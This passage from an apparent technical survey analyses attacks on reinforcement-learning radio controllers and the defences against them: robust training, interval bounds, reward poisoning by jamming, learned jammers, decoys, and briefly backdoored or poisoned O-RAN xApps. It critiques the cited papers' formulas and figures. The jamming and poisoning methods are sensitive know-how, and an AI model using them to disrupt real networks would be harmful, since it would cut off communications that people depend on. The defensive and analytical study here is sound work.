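The calculation starts with any estimate V of each state's value and applies the operator to it in rounds. For every state, the operator finds the allowed observation that leads π to the worst actions, then averages the reward and discounted future value that follow. Each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the policy's worst-case value. With γ = 0.3, five rounds reduce the error to less than 0.25% of its original size.

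The operator evaluates a policy but does not find the best one. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.99, in which the adversary can present any state as any other. The best policy for true observations scores 100, but the adversary reduces this to 0. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss scores 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observation. Under attack, no deterministic policy does as well in all three states. They also prove that sometimes no single policy has the highest worst-case value in every state.

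The example also shows why the designer must choose B(s) before training. If the adversary can present any state as any other, the controller may as well ignore the observation. If B(s) is too small, the controller will meet errors in the field that it never trained for. In the two-channel example from the previous section, the readings are 2 dB apart. Once each can be wrong by more than 1 dB, either channel could be the quieter one, and training cannot help the controller tell which.

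Zhang and colleagues also limit how much reward the adversary can take away:

V_π(s) − V_worst(s) ≤ α · max D( π(· | s), π(· | o) ), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

The maximum is over all states s and allowed observations o. R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D is the total variation distance, which measures how much the false observation changes the policy's action probabilities. A deep Q-network always takes the action with the highest score, so D is 0 if that action stays the same and 1 if it changes. When D is 1, the limit is useless because α is at least 2R_max/(1 − γ), the largest possible gap between any two policies. The result therefore gives a useful guarantee for a Q-network only if no allowed observation changes its action.

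### Two ways to keep the best action on top

In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a radio under jamming. Three small neural networks choose the radio's channel, power and modulation. Each is a double deep Q-network, which uses one copy of the network to choose the next action and another to score it, because a single copy tends to overestimate the value of the action it picks. Zhao and colleagues add a robustness penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss and give the two equal weight. They try two kinds of penalty.

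One kind uses simulated attacks. At each training step, the algorithm finds the action a* that scores highest in the true state. It then uses projected gradient descent to search for the allowed observation o* that most raises some other action above a*. The penalty is

max{ max_{a ≠ a*} Q(o*, a) − Q(o*, a*), −100 }

If another action scores 30 higher than a* under o*, the penalty is 30. Training lowers the penalty until a* scores 100 higher than every other action, after which the penalty stops affecting the weights. Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty of this form for Q-networks in 2020, so the main novelty here is its use against jamming.

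The search may be weaker than it sounds, because its 20 steps of size 1/20 can move each input by at most 1 unit. That is enough if the inputs are scaled so that the bound is about 1, but Zhao and colleagues give the bound as 10 watts per jammer and do not mention rescaling. If the inputs are in watts, the search would stay close to its random starting point.

The other kind of penalty uses interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used to train image classifiers. Instead of searching for one bad observation, the algorithm passes the whole range of allowed observations through the network. If the inputs to a layer lie between x_low and x_high, its outputs lie between

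z_low = W⁺x_low + W⁻x_high + b

z_high = W⁺x_high + W⁻x_low + b

Here b holds the layer's biases, W⁺ its positive weights and W⁻ its negative weights. A negative weight swaps the two ends of the range because a larger input gives a smaller output. The algorithm applies the activation function to both ends and continues layer by layer until it has a lowest and a highest possible Q-value for each action.

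Suppose a network's Q-value for each channel is 10 minus the interference sensed on it. The readings are 5 for channel A and 6 for channel B, and each may be wrong by 1. A's Q-value then lies in [4, 6] and B's in [3, 5]. These intervals overlap, so errors can change the choice. If A reads 6 and B reads 5, for example, A's Q-value is 4 and B's is 5. Suppose training then changes the weights so that the intervals become [4.5, 5.5] and [3, 4.2]. A's lowest value is now 0.3 above B's highest, so no allowed error can change the choice. The penalty adds up the overlaps between the best action's interval and those of the other actions, so it falls from 5 − 4 = 1 to zero.

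Zhao and colleagues' printed formula omits the swap for negative weights. In this example each reading has a weight of −1, so their formula gives A a "lowest" value of 6 and B a "highest" value of 3. It therefore finds no overlap, even though the choice can flip. The mistake would not affect the results if it appears only in the printed proof, but if the simulation code contains it too, the method's guarantee fails.

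Even with the correct formula, overlapping intervals do not always mean that the choice can change. If A scored x + 1 and B scored x, for the same reading x between 3 and 5, the intervals would again be [4, 6] and [3, 5], but A would always score 1 higher. The intervals do not reflect this because the method calculates each action's range separately. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals can be loose for an ordinary network, but found that training a network with them can make them tight.

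Zhao and colleagues also squeeze each interval towards its centre c:

g(Q) = c + (Q − c) · exp(−ψ|Q − c|), with ψ = 0.005

The squeezing function moves a Q-value 100 above the centre to 61 above it, and one 200 above to 74. Beyond 200 the output decreases, so a Q-value 400 above the centre ends up only 54 above it. If an interval extends more than 200 from its centre, its squeezed endpoints are no longer the highest and lowest squeezed values. This could well happen, since the modulation network's rewards can exceed 1,000. The centre also depends on the observation, so a false reading can move it.

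An earlier version of the interval penalty seems better designed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each overlap by the difference between the two actions' Q-values. Suppose channel B in the example had a reading of 5.1 instead of 6. Its interval would be [3.9, 5.9], and its overlap with A would grow from 1 to 1.9. Zhao and colleagues' penalty would nearly double, although B would now be only 0.1 worse than A. The weighted penalty would fall to 0.19, ignoring a small safety margin that Oikarinen and colleagues add.

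Both versions treat the action that currently scores highest as the right answer. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) criticises Oikarinen and colleagues' method for this, because that action may be wrong, in which case the penalty pushes training in the wrong direction. The same objection applies to both of Zhao and colleagues' penalties.

### What the anti-jamming simulation measured

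The simulation has one transmitter, one receiver, five channels and three jammers. Two jammers sweep the channels in a repeating pattern at about 32 W each. The third listens and, if it senses power above a threshold, attacks at 200 W in the next millisecond. The radio can change its channel every 3 milliseconds and its power and modulation every millisecond.

The paper's largest reported gain, 93.12% in throughput, comes from this timing rather than from robust training. The gain is over a radio that makes all three choices only once every 3 milliseconds, and both radios have perfect sensing.

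With perfect sensing, robust training reduced throughput only slightly. The controller trained on simulated attacks had 3.11% less throughput than an ordinary controller of the same design, and the one trained on intervals had 2.38% less.

Zhao and colleagues then added random errors to the sensed jammer power and ran each controller 200 times at each error size. At 10 W per jammer, the largest error the two robust controllers had trained for, both had higher median throughput than the ordinary controller, and their results varied much less from run to run. They report that the interval-trained controller's decisions did not change for errors within that bound. Above 10 W, all three controllers got worse, but the interval-trained one declined least. The paper presents these throughput results as distributions and gives no average losses.

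Zhao and colleagues report how often each controller made the choice that the ordinary controller makes with perfect sensing, a measure they call decision accuracy. The ordinary controller's accuracy fell to 42.2% at 20 W. The interval-trained controller's accuracy stayed at about 83.3% up to 10 W, while the attack-trained controller's was only 66.7% even without errors. However, decision accuracy is a poor guide to performance. The attack-trained controller made a different choice a third of the time but lost only 3.11% of throughput, so most of those choices must have been nearly as good.

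### How much protection this shows

The training aims at the worst allowed error, but the tests used random errors, which Zhang and colleagues found much easier to withstand. In their simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, an ordinary controller scored 3,168 with true observations, 2,915 with random errors and 734 under the strongest attack. A controller trained robustly with computed bounds scored 3,704, 3,709 and 1,224 in the same three conditions. The strongest attack cut this controller's score by two-thirds, even though random errors did not lower it.

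The 10 W bound is also wide enough that a controller cannot tell some situations apart. Zhao and colleagues add the errors for the three jammers, which allows an error of 30 W on each channel. A clear channel can then appear to have a 30 W jammer, and a channel with a 32 W jammer can look almost clear. Some readings therefore fit two situations with different best channels. A controller whose choice never changes within the bound must choose the same channel in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this confusion explains some of the interval-trained controller's deviations.

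Robust training may have sacrificed little performance because Zhao and colleagues' jammers were simple. They follow a set pattern or a detection threshold, and none of them learns. The power and modulation networks receive the slot's exact position within each 3-millisecond period, along with the sensed power. The radio can therefore learn to transmit at low power in the early slots and raise its power in the last one, before the reactive jammer can respond, while relying less on its sensor. Relying less on the sensor would probably reduce performance more against a jammer that changes its channels and sensing thresholds, like the one Sagduyu and colleagues simulated in 2025.

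Training also requires the true jammer power, which the algorithm uses to find the best action. As with the swarm radios' training, the true value is easy to get in a simulator but hard to get in the field, unless the unit has a more accurate receiver to check its readings against.

The error bound suits a faulty sensor better than an adversary. A manufacturer can measure a sensor's normal error, but an adversary can cause a larger one. If the 200 W jammer transmitted only while the radio was sensing, as the adversary in the previous section did, the error could be many times the bound. The bound also allows readings to fall, but a false signal normally adds power, so a one-sided bound would fit an over-the-air attack better. In the worked example, if readings can only rise, by up to 1, A's interval becomes [4, 5] and B's becomes [3, 4], so the adversary can at most force a tie.

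The control link is a further problem for a tactical network. The receiver sends its decisions to the transmitter over this low-rate link, and the simulation does not include attacks on it.

### A test against computed errors

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested robust training against errors chosen to do damage. Their controller is an xApp that assigns users to base stations in a simulated O-RAN network with 6 cells and 50 users. Its inputs come from the signal power that each user measures from each cell. They measured its coverage rate, the data rate at the 5th percentile of users. Without an attack, the xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of a conventional rule that connects each user to the cell with the strongest signal.

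The adversary alters the power readings so that as many users as possible move to the same large cell. An adversary that had the model's weights and could change each reading by up to 9 dB reduced the coverage rate by about 13%. Stronger attacks reduced it by up to 25%, which removed most of the xApp's advantage. An adversary with only a substitute model reduced coverage by about 10% at 9 dB, and larger changes did not remove the advantage. The network's total capacity hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only capacity would miss the attack.

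Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two defences. For adversarial training, they trained the model normally, then fine-tuned it on situations that arose under attack. For regularised training, they added the penalty that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. Both raised the coverage rate under attack by about 15% compared with no defence. At 21 dB, regularised training kept this gain, but the adversarially trained model did no better than the undefended one. If the 15% gain applies where the loss is 25%, coverage recovers from 75% to about 86% of its original level, which is slightly less than half of the loss.

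Adversarial training can give much worse results than this. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the hopping robot's controller during half of its training steps, its score with true observations fell from 3,168 to 174. Attacks during training change which situations the controller experiences, so the controller may never learn to do the task well. Balakrishnan and colleagues started from a model that already worked, which may explain their better result.

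The attacks with large changes would be hard to carry out by radio. To raise a power reading by 9 dB, an interferer must add about seven times the power already arriving, and the full attack sets 300 readings separately, one for each user and cell. Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested a more realistic attack that could reach only some of the users. With changes of up to 20 dB, the undefended model lost 15% of its coverage rate when the attack reached 10 users and 22% when it reached 20. Regularised training reduced these losses. A military unit with its own 5G network could face a similar attack if a jammer were close to a group of its users. The comparison with the conventional rule is uneven because Balakrishnan and colleagues gave that rule random errors instead of computed ones.

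### Certified and measured robustness

Testing a controller against an attack gives only a lower bound on its vulnerability. If the attack reduces the controller's reward to 80, a better attack may reduce it further. Interval bounds can instead overestimate vulnerability. Separated intervals prove that the controller's choice cannot change within the bound, but when the intervals overlap, the choice may or may not be able to change.

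Zhang and colleagues' results on Atari video games show that a controller can keep its score under attack even when many of its actions cannot be certified. On Pong, a controller trained with projected gradient descent kept its perfect score under attack, but they could not certify any of its actions. When they trained with computed bounds instead, they could certify all of them. On RoadRunner, the score of the controller trained with bounds did not fall under attack, yet they could certify only 47.5% of its actions. Training with bounds can also lower the score when there is no attack. On Freeway, the controller trained with bounds scored 30 with or without an attack, while the one trained with gradient descent scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 under one.

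A guarantee about actions does not always give a guarantee about throughput. If every action in a run stays the same, so does the reward, but once one action changes, the effect depends on everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified reward impossible for most tasks. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the reward with a method called the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the method uses the output bounds to find every action that could score highest, then takes the one with the lowest score under the true observation. With intervals of [4, 6] for A and [3, 5] for B, it would take B, but with [4.5, 5.5] and [3, 4.2], it could only take A.

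Zhao and colleagues could have calculated this for their radio, since their method already produces the intervals. They show intervals for two randomly chosen time slots but do not report the share of slots in which the intervals separate. Even if no decision changed in any of the 200 random runs, the data would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with changes in up to about 1.5% of runs, and an adversary would look for the errors that cause those changes.

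Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" because training cannot provide certificates for data the controller has not yet received. But a radio could calculate a new certificate in every slot by checking whether all observations within the error bound of its own reading lead to the same action. If they do, the true state leads to that action too, because it must lie within the same bound. This should take little computation for networks as small as Zhao and colleagues'. When the Q-value intervals of different actions overlap, the radio could choose the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value, a rule that Oikarinen and colleagues credit to earlier work.

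An adversary can also use output bounds. *FGGM* (2025) describes an attack on a learned scheduler for a multi-antenna base station. The adversary controls only part of the scheduler's observation and uses output bounds to choose its changes without knowing the exact values of the rest. Keeping some measurements secret may therefore protect a controller less than its designers expect.

### Training for a changed environment

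Distributionally robust training guards against a changed environment instead of a false reading. Its objective is

max_π min_{P: d(P, P₀) ≤ ε} E_P[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

P₀ describes the training environment, and d measures its distance from another environment P. This could help a radio that trained in open country but has to operate in a town, where signals fade differently.

Wireless research on this objective has so far dealt more with fading than with attacks. *Distributionally Robust Power Policies for Wireless Systems under Power Fluctuation Risk* (2024) keeps transmitter power within its limits almost all the time, even if the fading differs somewhat from what the designer assumed. Its model includes no adversary and no interference between links.

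The size of the set is as hard to choose here as it is for false observations. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a fixed ε can make training unstable or the policy too cautious, and proposes adapting ε during training. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) extends the approach to teams of learners, which resemble a network of radios more than a single link does.

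## Corrupted feedback while the controller is learning

The robust training described so far protects against false readings but not false rewards. If a controller keeps learning in the field, each jammed transmission on a good channel earns a reward of zero and lowers the controller's estimate of that channel. The estimate stays low after the jamming stops. This is a form of reward poisoning, and the attacker needs only a transmitter. The retraining variant of spectrum poisoning instead used false signals to corrupt the sensed readings in the training data.

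Suppose a Q-learning radio has a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores future rewards, so its update is

Q ← Q + 0.1 (r − Q)

A good action that earns 1 per slot has a value of 1. Each zero reward multiplies this value by 0.9, so ten of them reduce it to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Once the jammer stops, each true reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After n true rewards the value is 1 − 0.65 × 0.9ⁿ, which first passes 0.9 at n = 18. The radio must therefore choose this action in 18 clean slots to bring the value back above 0.9.

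The radio may stop choosing the good action. If another action earns a steady 0.6, the radio switches to it after five zero rewards, which lower the good action's value to 0.59. From then on it tries the good action only at random, about once in 100 slots if it picks randomly among ten actions in a tenth of all slots. A single true reward would raise the value to 0.63 and bring the radio back. But if the jammer also blocks the next five tries, the value falls to 0.35, and the radio needs five true rewards, or around 500 slots, to return. By blocking these occasional tries, a jammer can keep the radio off the good action for a long time with very few transmissions.

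A zero reward is accurate for the slot in which the jammer transmitted. It misleads the radio only if the radio uses it to predict what the action will earn after the jammer has gone. Defences are hard to design because a radio that ignores such rewards also ignores a jammer that stays.

### Jamming a controller that divides bandwidth

Several tests of this attack involve network slicing, in which a base station divides its bandwidth among services with different needs. Video needs a high data rate, a sensor network needs connections for many devices that each send little data, and remote vehicle control needs fast, reliable messages. The base station allocates bandwidth in resource blocks, each a narrow band of frequencies for a short time. A learned controller decides which requests get the blocks.

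*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a base station with 11 blocks and 30 users. About 1.5 new requests arrive in each 0.23-millisecond slot. A request has a priority between 1 and 5, occupies its blocks for up to ten slots, and can wait up to 20 slots for them. The base station uses Q-learning, and its reward is the total priority of the requests it serves. The US Army Research Office supported the work.

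The jammer cannot change the controller's observation, because the base station keeps its own record of free blocks and waiting requests. It can only make a request fail by jamming the block assigned to that request. The jammer senses the spectrum to find out which blocks are free, but it does not know what the users have requested or how important each request is. It runs its own Q-learning algorithm to choose which free blocks to jam, up to a fixed number at once. When a transmission fails, the user's device sends a negative acknowledgement, a short message asking the base station to try again. The jammer recognizes these messages by their length and timing, and earns a reward of 1 for each one it detects after jamming.

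Shi and colleagues compared this learned jammer with a random one and with a myopic one, which tries to cause the most failures in the current slot. Each attack lasted 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds. Without jamming, the base station's average reward was 3.03 per slot. Shi and colleagues counted the slots from the end of each attack until the average reward over the latest 1,000 slots returned to that level. Each cell below gives this recovery time, then the largest drop in average reward during the recovery.

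| Blocks jammed at once | Learned jammer | Myopic jammer | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,038 slots; 1.447 | 1,035 slots; 1.343 | 1,197 slots; 1.000 |
| 2 | 1,191 slots; 1.801 | 1,060 slots; 1.587 | 1,233 slots; 1.489 |
| 3 | 1,548 slots; 1.957 | 1,028 slots; 1.684 | 1,170 slots; 1.813 |
| 4 | 2,086 slots; 2.014 | 1,207 slots; 1.775 | 1,180 slots; 2.061 |
| 5 | 2,038 slots; 2.714 | 1,365 slots; 1.772 | 1,202 slots; 2.273 |

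When there were five blocks, the learned jammer removed 90% of the reward, even though it could jam fewer than half of them. It targets only free blocks, the ones the base station is about to assign.

Shi and colleagues report that learning increased the largest drop by up to 53% and the total lost reward by up to 59% compared with the myopic jammer, the weaker of the two alternatives in that test. Compared with random jamming of five blocks, the increases were 19% and 24%. Random jamming led to longer recoveries when the budget was one or two blocks, and to a slightly larger drop when it was four. The random-jamming figures are averages over 20 runs, but the paper gives no such average for the other two jammers, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

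The myopic jammer was the least effective at five blocks because it always makes the same choice in the same situation. The base station learned from the jammed rewards how to work around it, and its reward kept rising during the attack.

### How much of the damage outlasts the jamming

The 1,000-slot running average would by itself produce most of the reported recovery times of 1,000 to 2,000 slots, so these times may not indicate lasting damage. When the jamming stops, the average still covers 1,000 jammed slots, which would take another 1,000 slots to drop out even if the base station recovered instantly. The drop in average reward would shrink linearly over that period, so the total lost reward would be 500 times the initial drop. In the 11-block tests, the total lost reward that Shi and colleagues report is between 497 and 520 times the largest drop for every jammer and budget.

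For the learned jammer with five blocks, the excess over 500 times is about 53 units of reward, which the base station normally earns in 18 slots, or four milliseconds. If the reward stayed near its lowest level throughout the attack, the loss during the jamming was about 27,000 units. Recovery took 2,038 slots, twice the length of the averaging window, which suggests that something was still wrong after the jammed slots had dropped out of the window. But a shortfall of less than 2% would be enough to keep the average below its target for that long.

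The experiment shows that a jammer can block most of the traffic, but gives only weak evidence that corrupted learning does much further harm afterwards. A cleaner test would be to save a copy of the controller before the attack, then run it and the attacked controller on the same unjammed traffic. Any difference in reward would come from what the controller had learned during the attack.

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) follows three services through an attack and its aftermath, with a double deep Q-network as the controller. Video needs five of the 11 blocks, the low-latency service three and the sensors one. A jammer limited to five blocks learned to avoid video and jam the other two services, since it could jam both at once. After the attack, video recovered fastest, and the controller's reward eventually matched that of a controller that had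 never been attacked.

The scoring rule accounts for part of the slow recovery here too. The low-latency service must succeed in 95% of its requests over the latest 20 slots. It makes about eight requests in that window, so a single jammed request puts it in breach until that slot drops out. The controller loses 2 points per slot for each service in breach, while serving all three earns at most 1.3 at the stated priorities. With two services in breach, a slot in which everything succeeds still scores −2.7. The feedback therefore stays corrupted for up to 20 slots after the jamming ends, because the controller receives negative rewards for good decisions. The designers could avoid this by including the breaches in the observation.

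The simulation provides little evidence about whether the controller would relearn a difficult allocation, because the three services together need nine blocks and the base station has 11, so the best policy is to serve every request.

### Suspending updates, randomising choices and misleading the jammer

Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against their learned jammer. The first suspends learning when the running average of rewards drops by 10%, so that jammed rewards cannot change the Q-table. With a 1,000-slot average, an attack that removed 90% of the reward would not trigger the suspension for about 112 slots, whereas ten jammed slots do substantial harm in the example at the start of this section. Suspending learning also does not stop the jammer from blocking transmissions.

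The second defence makes the base station harder to predict. When several actions share the highest Q-value, the base station can pick one of them at random, which loses no reward if the Q-values are right. In a stronger version, it picks at random among all actions worth at least half as much as the best, which can reduce the reward considerably. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another 0.5, choosing evenly between them gives up a quarter of the reward on average. Neither version helps against a jammer that picks its blocks at random. *Robust Network Slicing* (2023) instead studies a learning jammer, with a defence based on a Nash equilibrium.

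The third defence falsifies the feedback that the jammer learns from. When the jammer attacks some of a user's blocks, the user's device sends its negative acknowledgement on an unjammed block. The jammer listens only on the blocks it attacked, so it concludes that the attack failed. If the jammer attacks all the user's blocks, the device sends several negative acknowledgements and the jammer overestimates its success. The jammer already senses every block to find the free ones, so it could also listen for acknowledgements on all of them, although Shi and colleagues argue that an adversary cannot overcome this defence because it cannot control what the devices send. On a military radio, moving the acknowledgements according to a secret key would make them harder to match to a particular attack.

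With 11 blocks, every defence shortened the recovery when the jammer could hit three or more at once, but randomising lengthened it when the jammer could hit only two. Randomising alone and all three defences combined reduced the lost reward in most cases. The other two defences did so less consistently when used alone.

With five blocks, the combined defence reduced the total loss from 418 to 321 when the jammer could hit two blocks, but increased it from 253 to 267 when the jammer could hit only one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the combination improves performance with five blocks as well as with 11, but with five it did so only against the stronger attack. A base station that randomised all the time would perform worse whenever the jammer was weak or absent.

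### When one controller teaches another

Corrupted learning can spread between controllers that share what they know. In transfer reinforcement learning, a new controller starts from the Q-values of an experienced one, which saves training time. *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Salehi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) simulates an expert that allocates resource blocks and a learner that allocates blocks and computing capacity. The learner adds the expert's Q-value for a matching situation to its own estimate. If jamming has lowered the expert's Q-value for a good action, the learner can inherit the error even if it was never jammed itself.

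The jammer senses which blocks carry a signal and learns where to interfere within a limited energy budget. Compared with no attack, throughput for ordinary data fell by about 50% and delay for the low-latency service rose by about 60%. These losses combine the effects of blocked transmissions, bad decisions and mistakes learned from corrupted values. Measuring the effect of the learned mistakes alone would require training a learner on corrupted values and then running it without jamming.

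Salehi and colleagues defend the network with decoys. An extra antenna transmits on unused blocks, chosen by a second learned model, so that the jammer mistakes them for blocks in use and attacks them. They report that this improved throughput by 80% and reduced delay by 70% compared with the network under attack.

The percentages reported for the defence make more sense as the share of the attack's harm that it undid than as reductions from the level under attack. If normal delay is 1, the attack raises it to 1.6, and removing 70% of the 0.6 increase leaves a delay of 1.18. A 70% reduction from 1.6 would give 0.48, less than half the delay of the network when it is not under attack, even though decoys add no capacity.

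The results for a simpler jammer, which predicts allocations with a basic neural network, support this reading. The table compares both readings, with performance under no attack set to 1, and uses the more exact figure of 54% for throughput loss under the learned jammer.

| Jammer and measure | Under attack | Defended, if the percentage applies to the attacked level | Defended, if it is the share of harm undone |
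|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, throughput | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Learned, delay | 1.60 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| Simpler, throughput | 0.73 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Simpler, delay | 1.36 | 0.23 | 1.06 |

Salehi and colleagues write that performance with the defence remained below the level without an attack, which fits only the second reading. On the first reading, the defended network would have 39% more throughput than normal under the simpler jammer. The defence still looks strong on the second reading.

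They also tested a version of suspended learning. It worked reasonably well against a constant jammer but did little against the learned one, because a jammer can keep jamming the blocks in use whether or not the controller is learning. Decoys address that direct blocking, while suspension only protects what the controller has already learned, so it helps mainly after the jamming stops.

Decoys would be awkward in a tactical network because they need spare blocks, extra power and up-to-date knowledge of where the jammer is transmitting, and they make the antenna easier to locate. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that the defence also fails if the jammer can predict the real allocations well enough to ignore the decoys.

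### Changing the reward from inside

A jammer can spoil the rewards only of transmissions it reaches, but an adversary inside the controller's software can choose any reward. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, attack a radio that controls both its own power and a reflecting panel that steers its signal around an obstacle. The radio learns with soft actor-critic, which uses two critics instead of one. When the critics disagree widely, the controller is usually unsure, so a false reward can do more harm.

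At each step, the attack compares the gap with the last 200 gaps. If the gap is in the top quarter, the attack subtracts 1.5 from the reward with a chosen probability. At a probability of one half, this corrupts about an eighth of all rewards, yet it lowered the radio's data rate more than corrupting every second reward did. Tashman and Cherkaoui plot these results from ten simulated runs and do not test any defence.

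The adversary must read both critics' estimates and change the reward before the controller learns from it, neither of which an outside jammer can do. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the wider literature on training-time attacks for assuming this kind of access, and proposes an attack through the software supply chain instead. For a military radio, a supply-chain attack is more plausible than a live connection to its critics.

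*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) tests a simple defence on a similar radio. The adversary reverses the sign of the reward whenever the controller has been doing well. The controller first collects ten rewards that it assumes are clean. It then limits each new reward to a range from −2 to 2 and discards any that lie more than a set distance from the average of those it has accepted. In the simulation, setting that distance to one standard deviation gave a higher data rate throughout the attack than no defence.

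Such a strict filter also discards good information. If honest rewards follow a bell curve, a limit of one standard deviation removes 32% of them, including unusually high rewards that might reveal a better action. The remaining rewards have a standard deviation about 54% of the original, so a filter that recalculates its limit from them will keep narrowing unless the designer sets a minimum. Because the filter adjusts to gradual change, an adversary could also evade it by lowering the rewards a little at a time.

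Limiting the range of rewards is a useful precaution, but adversaries can adapt to it. A backdoor makes a controller behave normally until a particular input triggers a harmful action. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier backdoor attacks relied on rewards far outside the natural range and failed once the training software enforced that range. It then presents a new attack that works within the range.

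Backdoors also threaten learned controllers in O-RAN. *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) studies how an adversary can manipulate an xApp's decisions by poisoning its training data. Freezing the xApp's weights afterwards does not remove the backdoor. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) therefore aims to detect and clean up xApps that an adversary may have compromised before installation.

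### When a drop in reward is genuine

Suspending updates reduces performance if the network really has changed. Suppose the good action in the first example stops working because the receiver has moved behind a hill. After five failures, a radio that keeps learning switches to the alternative, which is worth 0.6. A radio with frozen values still rates the old action at 1, so it keeps choosing that action and loses 0.6 in every slot until it starts learning again.

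Shi and colleagues say when to suspend learning but not when to resume it, which matters just as much. If the controller waits for its reward to return to normal, it may wait forever, because its old policy may be unable to earn that reward in the new conditions. In a tactical network, where radios move and links form and break, a 10% drop in reward must be common even without a jammer, so suspending learning after such a drop would often stop the controller from adapting just when it needed to.

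A better approach may be to keep learning but store jammed experience separately. The two-row Q-table described at the start does this, with one row used after a jammed slot and the other after a clear slot. If the radio ignored future rewards and ten slots in a row were jammed, only the first zero reward would change the clear row, lowering a value of 1 to 0.9. The other nine would update the jammed row, where they are accurate. None of the three slicing controllers observes whether a jammer is active, so each mixes jammed and clear experience in the same estimates.

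To use two rows, the radio must tell jamming from a lost link. A failed message with strong received power suggests interference, while a failure with weak power suggests distance or terrain. To disguise jamming as a lost link, an adversary would have to block the message without raising the power the receiver senses.

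## Jammers that learn to predict the controller, and defences by randomised or switched policies

A jammer that can predict which channel a radio will use next can block the transmission without detecting it first. In 2020, Wang and colleagues built such a jammer to attack the 16-channel radio described earlier. With no jammer, the radio picks a good channel about 95% of the time if it always follows its policy, and just over 85% of the time if it tries a random channel in a tenth of slots to keep adapting. The jammer cut the second figure to about 14%. A radio choosing channels at random with no jammer would pick a good one 12.5% of the time, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of learning.

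### How the jammer learns the radio's habits

The jammer, like the radio it attacks, is an actor-critic learner. It is rewarded for picking the radio's channel. It alternates between listening and jamming, and trains on the radio's undisturbed behaviour while it listens.

Jamming changes the behaviour that the jammer is trying to predict. A jammed radio updates its policy, tries other channels and, if the jamming lasts long enough, settles on a new policy that the jammer has not learned. The jammer therefore stops before this happens. The old policy then earns good rewards again, so the radio returns to it and the jammer's model is accurate again. The jammer also stops training while the radio is doing badly, because the radio's choices are then erratic and training on them would make the model less accurate.

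When Wang and colleagues limited the jammer to at most 30% of slots, it attacked only the slots where its confidence was highest, and the radio's accuracy still fell to 34.6%. Blocking 30% of slots can directly remove at most 30 percentage points, which would leave accuracy at 55% or more. The remaining drop of at least 20 points must come from the jamming's effect on the radio's later choices, through the false −1s in its memory and the updates they cause. The most common burst lasted a single slot, so in the field the jamming could easily pass for ordinary fading.

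### Making the 16-channel radio harder to predict

Wang and colleagues tested three defences against a jammer with no such limit, which kept learning during the tests.

The simplest defence randomises the radio's choice. The actor network ranks the channels by how likely they are to be good, and the radio picks the channel of rank i with a set probability p(i) instead of always taking the top one. The radio then adjusts these probabilities by a form of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a method that engineers use to keep a machine close to a target by responding to its recent error, its accumulated error and the trend. The weight on rank i is

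w(i) = p(i) + K_P(i) · A₁₀ + K_I(i) · A₂₀₀ + K_D(i) · (A₂₀₀ − A′₂₀₀)

A₁₀ and A₂₀₀ count the successes in the last 10 and 200 slots, and A′₂₀₀ counts those in the 200 slots before that. The radio sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. The K constants are larger for lower-ranked channels, so a radio that is doing well moves some of its choices to channels it considers worse. This makes sense against a jammer that stops to listen. A sudden recovery probably means that the jammer is training, and if the radio then followed its best policy, the jammer would learn that policy.

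Accuracy rose to 39%, assuming that a jammed radio can tell whether its channel would otherwise have been good and, if so, records a reward of 0.5 instead of −1. Without that assumption, accuracy was about 30%. The defence needs no advance training or assumptions about the jammer, but it wastes many slots because only two of the 16 channels are good.

In a more effective defence, the radio imitates the jammer by training a second network on its own past choices to predict which channel it will choose. The radio takes its first-choice channel unless this network predicts that the jammer will target it, in which case the radio draws a channel at random, usually a lower-ranked one. Always moving to the second choice would be worse, because the jammer could learn that rule too.

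With this defence, accuracy settled at about 90%. The imitation picked the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time on average. The size of the imitation's network did not affect the result, and rewarding it differently changed the final accuracy by less than 2%. However, the defence assumes the jammer is also an actor-critic learner, and the experiment included no other kind. A jammer that used information the radio lacks, or that did not try to match the radio's choices, could be much harder to imitate.

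The remaining defence switches between two policies that move through the channels in different orders. Suppose one policy uses five channels in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other uses them in the order 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. After channel 1, one policy goes to 2 and the other to 5. A jammer that has learned the forward order is wrong in every slot once the radio reverses it. Wang and colleagues measure the similarity of two policies as

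R = Σ M₁[a, b] · M₂[a, b] / ( Σ M₁[a, b] · Σ M₂[a, b] )

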